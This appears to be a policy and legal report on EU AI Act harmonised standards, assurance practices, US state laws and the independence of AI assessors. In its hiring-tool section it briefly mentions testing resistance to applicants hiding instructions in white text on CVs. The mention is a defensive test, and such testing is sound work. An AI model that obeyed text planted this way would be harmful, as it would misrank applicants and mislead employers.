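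Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. The standard was published the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It had no legal effect at that point, because a harmonised standard has none until it is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. A developer could therefore have advertised conformity with EN 18286 in August 2026 without having any presumption of conformity with the Act.

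The presumption became available on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which cites EN 18286. The presumption will have little practical use until the duty in Article 17 begins to apply in December 2027.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), requires a provider to have a strategy for complying with the law, assigned responsibilities, and procedures for testing, data management, suppliers, changes and serious incidents. Many of these also appear in ISO/IEC 42001, but the draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. It notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes what customers expect. A developer could therefore follow EN 18286 without asking whether the blade tool saves the operator any money.

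#### What Annex ZA includes

Annex ZA of the draft lists all 13 points of Article 17(1), which range from test procedures to record-keeping. It also lists the Article 11 duty to draw up technical documentation before sale and the Article 72 duty to monitor systems after sale. It lists the point about risk management on the condition that the provider also uses a risk-management system that complies with Article 9.

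Article 17(2) lets providers adapt their quality management to the size of their organisation, provided they keep the necessary rigour. The draft annex marks this provision as not covered. A developer with six employees may therefore combine several roles in one person, but following the standard gives it no presumption that this simplification complies with Article 17(2). Providers have to check the annex in the published edition, because the committee can change the draft after the public enquiry.

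The annex does not include the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. If the developer whose tests were well organised but used only cracks on new blades followed EN 18286, its test procedures might be presumed to satisfy Article 17. Its model may still breach Article 15 if it misses 20% of cracks on old blades, so an authority could accept the procedures but order the tool off the market.

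#### Does Article 40 extend to quality management?

EN 18286 may also be unable to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40(1) refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers.

Several documents support a narrow reading of the presumption. The European Commission's 2025 request for standards describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. The draft of EN 18286 also defines the Act's essential requirements as those in Section 2, although Annex ZA lists Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements". The Commission's checklist calls for requirements about a product's design and properties, not about a company's competence or resources. It therefore fits quality management poorly, since quality management is largely about the company.

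The argument for a broad reading is based on the institutions' actions. The Commission requested a standard on quality management, assessed it and cited it, which would have little point if the citation covered only the sentence on technical documentation. In July 2026 the legislators added a passage to Article 40(2) about future standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law. The passage refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3, which suggests that the legislators thought a presumption could extend to providers' obligations, but they left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged.

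Authorities will probably accept the broad reading, since the Commission published the reference for this purpose, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Court chose the narrow reading, a provider who had followed EN 18286 would have to prove that its quality-management system complies with Article 17, instead of the authority having to prove that it doesn't. The provider's records under the standard would still be useful evidence.

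### The standards still missing

The draft European standard prEN 18286 (the prefix "prEN" marks a draft) includes a plan for how JTC 21 would divide the other requirements.

| Subject | Standard | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, part 1 | 12 to 14 |
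| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, part 2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

The draft's table labels both parts of prEN 18229 "Trustworthiness Part 1". This is a misprint, because the text and bibliography assign accuracy and robustness to part 2. The draft also uses the number prEN 18284 for both the data standard and a framework on conformity assessment. It describes the set of standards as "continually evolving", so providers would do better to search for them by title than by number.

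The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-2, matters most for whether a system performs as intended. The verification clause in the draft of EN 18286 refers to it for methods of testing accuracy. A developer can therefore set up a quality-management system under EN 18286 before JTC 21 has finished the standard that explains how to test the product.

The most specific document for the blade tool would be prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision. But the draft lists it as a "supporting" standard, alongside documents on bias, logging and language processing, and notes that not every harmonised standard will have an Annex ZA or a citation. The developer could follow prEN 18281 in full and still need prEN 18229-2 for a presumption of conformity on accuracy.

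JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how its standards fit together. *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, states that the guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. Therefore, not every JTC 21 document has legal effect.

### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. By late 2025 the standards were clearly going to miss the first date. The Commission proposed to make the rules' start date depend on when standards and other support became available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

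The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were originally due to apply. The legislators gave two main reasons in the recitals. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. The legislators believed that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much.

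If the rules had applied only once the standards were ready, providers would not have had to comply without them. But slow committee work could then have delayed the law, and some committee members work for companies that the law will bind. Fixed dates let providers plan and give the committees a deadline, although the rules will now apply even if the accuracy standard is not ready.

The timetable is tight. EN 18286 took about a year from the enquiry draft to citation, including three months between adoption and citation. If another draft goes out for enquiry in January 2027 and moves at the same pace, it will be cited in January 2028, a month after the rules begin for Annex III uses. Even a citation in November 2027 would not help much, because a developer might need months to collect test data in the way the standard requires.

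The delay also lets more systems avoid the new requirements. A developer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model of its tool before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the requirements. A significant design change ends this exemption. A developer that expects to fail the accuracy requirement therefore has a reason to put its tool on sale by November 2027 and leave the design unchanged, even if an improved version would find more cracks.

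### Private bodies and public law

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that the Commission was letting private organisations write rules with legal effect without the openness that lawmaking requires.

The group relied on James Elliott Construction, a 2016 judgment in a dispute about building stone. In that case, the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and gave weight to the Commission's control over the standard-setting process. The group's argument is that if a standard is part of the law, those who write it should be as accountable as other lawmakers.

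The European Commission replied that it has controls at each stage: it issues the request, monitors the drafting, reviews the result and decides whether to cite it. Providers are also free to meet the legal requirements in another way. The European Ombudsman accepted much of this defence in its decision of 25 November 2026, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before it approves them.

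These controls are better at blocking bad standards than at producing good ones. The Commission acknowledges that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal conditions, yet technical choices can determine how much protection people receive. For example, a standard on vision systems might let developers count a crack as found if the model marks it in at least one of five photographs. More tools would pass than if the standard required at least three. The Commission could reject the standard, but with the rules about to apply, it would have to weigh accepting a doubtful standard against having none.

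#### Who may read the standards

People normally have to pay to read a standard. On iTeh Standards' sales page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), customers can download EN 18286 after they buy it. A rejected job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool breaks the law would have to pay to find out what the provider's quality-management system should contain.

In March 2024, in a case brought by the non-profit organisations Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that reasoning, since October 2026 the Commission has had to disclose EN 18286 on request, which is less convenient for readers than free publication. It does not have to disclose the drafts of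 the other AI standards.

The judgment did not settle who may see how a standard was developed. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on meeting minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also says that it does not hold documents showing who employs the experts.

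The outcome was a compromise. The Ombudsman issued suggestions for greater openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but they do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything.

#### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory also argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025, which indicated that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission added that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of standards.

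The figure is weak evidence of balance. It combines academics with "independents", and the Commission did not say in its reply how many of the independents are consultants with corporate clients. Counting experts also shows little about who writes the drafts. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week in committee meetings can propose more text than a volunteer who attends once a month. Outsiders cannot check either point because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what.

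EU money offsets some of the imbalance. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for their work on standards in all fields. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. An organisation for small businesses leads the group that drafted the standard. This helps balance the influence of large technology companies, though small AI developers also have an interest in undemanding rules.

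#### Can a standard protect a fundamental right?

Earlier product standards dealt mostly with physical hazards, which engineers can assess by measuring things like temperature or breaking load. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Whether an interference with a right is justified often depends on the person and the circumstances, and a committee of technical experts has no obvious authority to decide that in advance. The Commission also prefers reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices, which makes it harder to write standards that protect these rights.

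A standard can avoid some of this difficulty by regulating how a provider makes decisions. The draft of EN 18286 recommends that providers consult the people their system may affect, starting before they design it. The consultation can cover which risks are acceptable and may lead a provider to change the system's intended purpose. However, this advice is in an informative annex, so providers do not have to follow it.

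Someone must also choose the numerical thresholds that a procedure leaves open. Suppose a future standard accepted a hiring tool if it selected women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. A tool that chose 100 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women would pass. A rejected woman might then discover that the tool had marked her down for a CV gap from maternity leave. The test result could help the provider show that it had checked for bias under the AI Act, but she could still sue under discrimination law, and a court would want to know why the tool had rejected her.

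## What a standard without EU recognition can do in law

A company that sells a hiring tool does not gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act by following DNV-RP-0671 and holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These steps can still help it legally, because the Act lets providers prove compliance by other means, and some legislators, regulators and courts elsewhere give weight to voluntary standards under their own rules.

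### Compliance by other means

Most of the harmonised standards for the Act do not exist yet, so many providers will have to explain what they did instead. Point 7 of the technical documentation list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a provider that has applied no cited standard to give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the high-risk requirements. The provider must also list any other relevant standards and technical specifications it applied. DNV-RP-0671 probably fits the broad EU definition of a technical specification, so a provider that applied it can list it, even though it is not a standard in the EU's legal sense.

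An authority learns little from the name of a standard alone, because DNV's practice has no pass mark and ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own risk criteria. The provider therefore has to describe what it claimed about the tool, how it tested those claims and why it considers the results good enough.

Point 7 requires a provider to describe other solutions only "where no such harmonised standards have been applied". A provider that follows EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management, has applied one, so on a literal reading it could skip the description even though EN 18286 does not cover the accuracy requirement. An authority is unlikely to accept that reading, and the provider would save little work, because other points in Annex IV still require the assumptions behind the design, the metrics and the reasons they suit the system, the expected accuracy overall and for particular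 groups of people, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed.

A good assurance case contains most of this material, though not in the order an authority expects. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains how to structure the documentation and where to put items such as the risk plan. Small and medium-sized companies can instead use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. Companies that choose this option must use the official form, so they would keep their assurance case as supporting evidence.

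Article 8 requires a provider to take the state of the art into account, and published methods can also help it show that it has done so. An authority has less reason to question how a provider calculated recall if the provider followed the definition in ISO/IEC TS 4213, whereas a provider that uses its own measure should expect to explain why.

A provider that wants an authority's opinion before selling its system can apply to join a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests its system for a limited time under official supervision. The 2026 amendments require every member state to have one running by August 2027. Article 57 of the Act lets the provider use the authority's exit report as evidence, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it positively into account. But taking part gives no presumption of conformity. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory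 Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists this among the reasons companies may stay away, along with worries about confidentiality. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, which would let companies choose the most convenient one.

### A hiring tool under Articles 9 to 15

Suppose a provider sells software that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs. The top claim in its assurance case is that at least 60% of the applicants in the tool's top fifth would still be in the job, with a satisfactory rating, after a year. To test this, an employer hires 200 applicants without looking at their scores. Of the 40 in the tool's top fifth, 30 succeed, which supports the 60% claim with 95% confidence. Of the other 160, 72 succeed, or 45%, so the scores seem to distinguish between applicants.

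| Article of the AI Act | What the assurance case can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The known risks, and tests against thresholds fixed beforehand | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether staff keep the process going |
| 10, data | That the data resemble the people who will apply | Whether the provider may lawfully use sensitive data to look for bias |
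| 11, technical documentation | Assumptions, test reports and reasons for the metrics | The other items in Annex IV |
| 12, record-keeping | That somebody can reconstruct a ranking from the logs | The logging function itself, which engineers have to build |
| 13, information for deployers | Accuracy figures and known limitations | Clear instructions for recruiters |
| 14, human oversight | Tests of how often recruiters notice a bad ranking | Whether the employer gives recruiters enough time and authority |
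| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The success rate, and results under changed conditions and attack | Whether those levels are "appropriate" |

The assurance case helps most with Article 15. Besides the hiring test, it could include a test of an attack in which applicants hide instructions to the software in white text on their CVs. But an authority still has to decide whether a 60% success rate is appropriate when 51% of all the people hired in the test succeeded. The provider can argue that the tool improves on chance, but the authority may reply that the gain is too small to justify errors that deny good applicants a job.

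Article 10 creates a practical difficulty for outside assessors. Checking whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law treats data on ethnic origin as a "special category". Article 4a, which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, lets providers use such data to detect bias only when strictly necessary. The provider must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It may not let other parties access the data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

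Read literally, these conditions prevent the provider from giving the data to a DNV assessor. The assessor could write the test program and let the provider's staff run it, but would then see only the totals. If a second assessor doubted the result two years later, the provider might already have deleted the data, as the law requires. The assurance case should therefore record the method and results in enough detail for a reader to judge them without the original files.

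To test human oversight under Article 14, testers could give recruiters a list that deliberately ranks 20 strong applicants near the bottom, and count how many the recruiters still pick out. The result applies only to the test conditions. If recruiters had three minutes per CV in the test but the employer allows them 30 seconds, the provider's result is weak evidence of how well oversight works at that employer.

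A provider with good evidence on all seven articles still needs a quality-management system under Article 17, which DNV's practice does not cover. ISO/IEC 42001 can supply many of the procedures and records, and the 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies meet this duty in a simplified way. The provider must also complete the conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and put the CE marking on the product. By signing, it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance, and it keeps that responsibility even if an assessor's report is favourable.

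### DNV's promise and its disclaimer

DNV has described the legal value of its practice in several ways. In the summary at the top of Pedersen's article, the practice's aim is to demonstrate conformity with the AI Act. In the body of the article, this is "one aim" of a generic approach that is not tied to any jurisdiction. In an October 2023 press release, DNV called its practices a basis for companies "to ensure they meet relevant requirements". But according to Operations Engineer's summary, the practice does not offer legal advice to ensure compliance.

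The statements are compatible if the practice helps with evidence and leaves the legal conclusions to somebody else. An engineer can use the practice to show that 30 of 40 top-ranked applicants succeeded. The legal questions include whether the tool is high-risk, whether its accuracy is appropriate and whether the provider may use data on ethnic origin. Agrell makes a similar division in the DNV article *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application*, writing that judging a system against the Act takes legal knowledge and assurance expertise, as well as knowledge of the AI and the industrial process it affects.

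DNV's promotional material is less clear about the practice's limits. *Businesses urged to act now to ensure compliance with EU AI Act*, a DNV interview with Pedersen, acknowledges that the practice is not "a stand-alone recipe for compliance", but the missing parts it then names are DNV's companion practices. A provider could buy and follow all of them and still have no declaration of conformity.

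DNV published the practice in September 2023, nine months before the legislators signed the Act, so its "practical interpretation" is of a proposal. The legislators also amended the Act in July 2026. A provider using the 2023 edition should therefore compare every legal claim in its assurance case with the current text. The advice on structuring an argument is less dated because it does not depend on the wording of the law.

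### Self-certifying an emotion recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a start-to-finish trial of another unrecognised document, an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue works as a long questionnaire about six aspects of a system, including fairness, reliability and transparency. The system assessed came from RIOT, an art installation in which software detects emotions in a visitor's face through a webcam and the film on screen changes in response.

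Nobody was maintaining the original software, so the researchers rebuilt its model. The rebuilt version had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and got 54% of the photographs right, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Further tests showed that the model gave almost equal probability to all four emotions, a weakness that was not apparent from the accuracy figure. Its average confidence in its answers was only 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, was 1.38, and the maximum for four answers is ln 4, or about 1.39.

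The researchers also found that the photographs had no labels for age, sex or race, so they could not check for fairness. They added these labels and a third collection of photographs, and trained a larger model.

| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
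| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.6% |

The researchers applied only the reliability and fairness parts of the catalogue, and the improved model passed both. They did not have time to apply other relevant parts. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the mix of photographs between the measurements. Still, applying the catalogue led them to find and repair real faults, and they conclude that it is a useful guide during development.

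The pass deserves less weight because the researchers assessed their own system and accepted a result for older people well below the 60% minimum they applied overall. Their reasons were that they could not find more photographs of people over 70 and that older people are not the installation's main audience. They also counted the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. The old model reported low confidence in answers that were often correct, but the new one is 79% confident and right 68% of the time, which makes it overconfident if both figures come from the same photographs.

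Autischer and colleagues state that their result does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not one of the Act's conformity assessment procedures. A provider would also have to check that nobody will use the system in a banned way, such as reading the emotions of staff at work, and set up quality management and monitoring. The legal obstacle is larger for this system than for the hiring tool. Emotion recognition belongs to the biometrics category, so until there are harmonised standards or common specifications for the high-risk requirements, a provider that wants to sell such a system once the rules apply will need a notified body, even if it has certified itself thoroughly.

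### Turning the Act into 66 checks

Buscemi and colleagues started from the Act instead of an existing catalogue. They grouped its duties under 11 headings. Seven come from a Commission expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the researchers added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They split the headings into 48 narrower requirements and attached 66 verification activities to them, drawing on ISO standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and research papers. They labelled each activity by whether the assessor examines the data, model, process or final product.

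For the hiring tool, the list would prompt an assessor to look for gaps in the data, apply fairness metrics to protected groups and check that recruiters can override a ranking. The assessor would be less likely to forget a whole subject, and two assessors using the list could compare their work item by item.

The list covers procedures much better than performance. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and the other 53 are controls, such as confirming that a policy exists. The only method listed under accuracy is calibration, which checks whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This check would have exposed the overconfidence in the emotion model. But if half of all applicants would succeed in a job, a hiring tool that gives every applicant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't help an employer choose between them. An assessor would have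 to catch this problem when reviewing the technical documentation, where the list includes performance evidence tied to the intended purpose.

The researchers illustrate the list with software from the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe tests the engineers had already run, using heavy simulated traffic and artificial attacks. Others are instructions for future work, such as ensuring that the software falls back on simpler rules if its model fails. The researchers report no detection rates and do not compare the verdicts of different assessors, so the example shows that people can fill in the list for a real system, but not that their conclusions will be reliable.

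It is also unclear which law applies to the example. Road vehicles come under Section B of the Act's Annex I. For their safety components, the Act leaves most high-risk requirements to vehicle law, which does not yet include them. An assessor could therefore complete all 66 activities for a system to which Articles 9 to 15 do not directly apply.

### Texas and Colorado

Some American legislators have considered rewarding companies for following voluntary frameworks, usually with a safe harbour. This is a rule that protects defendants from liability if they meet certain conditions.

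Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, a court must presume that a company used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. That presumption applies whether or not the company follows a standard. A separate defence mentions the generative AI profile of the NIST framework or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly count as another recognised framework. DNV-RP-0671 is a less obvious candidate because it is a company's guide to assuring systems.

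Law firms disagree about what the defence covers. Greenberg Traurig describes substantial compliance with the NIST framework or a similar standard as enough by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance with the framework as a condition for protecting companies that discover their own violations. The statute's wording supports this narrower reading. It protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing, following state guidelines or, if the defendant substantially complies with a framework, an internal review.

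Suppose a manager has deliberately set a company's hiring tool to mark down older applicants. If the company discovers this through a test, it has a defence whether or not it follows the framework, but if it discovers this through an internal review, it has to follow the framework to have a defence. If a rejected applicant complains to the attorney general before the company knows, following the framework helps only on Greenberg Traurig's reading.

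The defence is also of limited value because the law prohibits so little. A company breaks the rule on discrimination only if it intends to discriminate, and worse results for one group do not by themselves prove intent. The law does not prohibit a hiring tool that predicts nothing. An assurance case could still be useful in an investigation, since the attorney general may ask for the metrics a company uses, the system's known limitations and a description of its monitoring. Each violation that a company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

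Colorado came close to giving frameworks a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act included a defence for companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected the violations they found, but the state replaced the Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, following the two documents is still sound practice but is no longer a defence written into Colorado law. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), does not mention such a defence either. Articles and sales pages from before May 2026 may still advertise the defence.

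The new duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them. The legislators dropped the duties of care and risk management. Developers of a hiring tool will have to tell employers about its intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations and how to review its output. Employers will have to notify applicants, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision.

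An assurance case would supply much of the developer's information, and it could affect who pays if a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. Colorado courts will divide liability between developer and employer by relative fault, and a developer is generally not liable if the employer used the tool outside its documented purpose. If the call-centre tool's documents limit it to new applicants, an employer that uses it to choose managers will find it hard to hold the developer liable.

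### Regulators and public buyers

Under US federal law on medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recognise all or part of a standard published by a national or international standards organisation. A manufacturer may then declare that its device conforms. The FDA normally accepts the declaration for the requirement that the standard covers, so the manufacturer may have to submit less test data. The agency still decides whether the device may go on sale. The FDA can therefore recognise an ISO standard that has not been cited in the EU's Official Journal, but a private company's recommended practice is unlikely to qualify.

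British policy concentrates on assessors. In September 2025, the UK government published a roadmap for developing the market for third-party AI assurance. The government plans to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which may lead to professional certification. This could help a buyer choose a competent assessor, but the assessor's report would not create a presumption of conformity.

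Public buyers in the EU can make voluntary standards matter commercially, within limits. Directive 2014/24/EU, the main law on public procurement, lets a city council specify what it needs by describing the required performance or by referring to standards. If it refers to a standard, it must add "or equivalent" and consider bidders who prove they meet the requirement in another way. A council that wants a hiring tool could ask for evidence that at least 60% of top-ranked applicants succeed, with a stated level of confidence. If it accepted only an assessment under DNV-RP-0671, a bidder with equally good evidence of another kind would have grounds to complain.

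### Contracts and lawsuits

Private buyers have more freedom, but they need to word their contracts carefully. If an employer's contract requires only that the provider "follow DNV-RP-0671", the provider has promised only to use a method. It could carry out every step, find that 40% of top-ranked applicants succeed, and report this without breaking the contract. An employer that wants a particular result should write the 60% claim into the contract, along with the test, the edition of the practice and the right to read the whole assurance case.

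Parties cannot always shift liability by contract. Colorado's new law voids any clause that indemnifies a party for its own discrimination. An employer there could not make an AI developer pay for the employer's own discriminatory decisions, regardless of what the developer had agreed to or which certificates it held. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

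In negligence cases, judges in many countries treat a respected standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but it is rarely conclusive. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer of blade-inspection software could likewise follow DNV-RP-0671 and still be held liable if it knowingly sold the software for use on old blades after testing it only on new ones.

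The developer's care matters less under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A walker injured by a falling blade does not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. Following a voluntary standard is not a defence, though it may help the developer argue that the tool was as safe as people could expect. If the tool breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court must presume that it was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The directive does not help a rejected job applicant, because it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not lost wages from a job the applicant never had.

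Courts can also order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include its assurance case. A careful argument supported by test results from old blades would help the developer's defence. But if the assurance case records that nobody tested the tool on blades more than three years old, the walker's lawyer will use that against the developer.

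## How far an assurance verdict can be trusted

A wind-farm operator who receives a favourable report on the blade tool has to decide how much to believe it, because the operator did not choose the test photographs or count the missed cracks. The report's value depends on who judged the evidence, who paid them, and how much the developer let them see.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

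Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the product.

| Kind | Who assesses | In the blade example | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation that supplies the product | The developer's engineers test their own tool | They want to sell it |
| Second-party | A buyer or other user | The operator sends engineers to the developer | They may lack time, expertise or access |
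| Third-party | Someone independent of supplier and user | An outside firm examines the tool | The supplier usually pays the firm |

Independence and competence are separate qualities. The developer's best engineer may know exactly where the model fails but has a reason to keep quiet about it. A retired judge has no stake in the sale but might not notice that every test photograph shows a new blade. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for outsiders who examine the company's work. Under the independence requirement, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

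Accreditation is a formal check that a certifier is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which may not compete with the certifiers it checks. The body's staff read a certifier's procedures and accompany some of the certifier's auditors on visits, but they do not repeat the audits.

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore more credible than an unaccredited one, but it still gives no error rate for the blade model. Accreditation applies only to named activities. A firm's accreditation to certify management systems does not cover assessing a blade tool under DNV-RP-0671, so the operator should ask what the accreditation covers.

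### When the assessed company pays

A developer usually chooses and pays its certifier. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor, although a lenient certifier risks its reputation if somebody finds out.

Suppose an assessor earns €50,000 a year from a developer and would keep the contract for five years by passing the tool, but lose it by failing the tool. A strict verdict costs the assessor €250,000 in fees. If there is a 2% chance that anyone discovers an undeserved pass, leniency pays unless discovery would cost the assessor more than:

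€250,000 / 0.02 = €12.5 million

A large firm with a valuable name could lose that much, but a small one might not have that much to lose. The chance of discovery also varies with the product. If a blade falls on a footpath, investigators will read the assessor's report. Rejected job applicants rarely learn that a hiring tool misjudged them, so reputation gives the tool's assessor less reason to be strict.

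Some of the best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had others repeat some of the measurements, and later added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

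The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The experiment also depended on someone being able to measure the same chimney again. An operator could add a similar check by having a second team search a sample of blades for cracks that the developer's assessor did not count.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with companies paying their own assessors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although it considers pooled or government funding preferable. Anthropic says in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. An assessor with that much invested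 in a client's programme has a reason to want to keep the client.

#### One company as author, adviser and assessor

DNV wrote DNV-RP-0671, and it also sells training, advice and assessment. A firm in this position may favour requirements that create work for its assessors. If it also helped the developer argue for the 5% claim, it would have to criticise its own work to find the argument inadequate. The arrangement also has an advantage, because the people who wrote the method probably understand it best.

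The usual defence is to separate advice from certification. Certifiers of management systems may not advise their clients, and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a person who has advised a client must wait two years before auditing it. These rules do not automatically apply to a private assessment under DNV-RP-0671, so an operator who wants similar protection should put it in the contract.

The operator could also choose and pay the assessor, and negotiate a lower price for the tool in return. The assessor would then have less reason to please the developer. This works best before the operator has committed to the purchase, because a manager who has already announced the new tool may also want a favourable report.

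### Does certification change what companies do?

Older management standards have been in use long enough for researchers to study their effects. Researchers have to separate the effect of a certificate from selection, the tendency of better companies to apply for one.

Suppose certified factories have 7 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and uncertified ones have 11. Before any of them applied, the figures were 10 and 12. The usual calculation compares the two changes:

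(7 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −2

The gap between the two groups was four injuries per 1,000 workers, but a gap of two existed before certification. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, certification prevented the other two injuries per 1,000 workers.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found that American workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to obtain certification to OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of the workplace-safety standard ISO 45001, and that certification then reduced their injuries further. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their emissions more than others, even after accounting for past emissions and the decision to seek certification.

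The results for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, are more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

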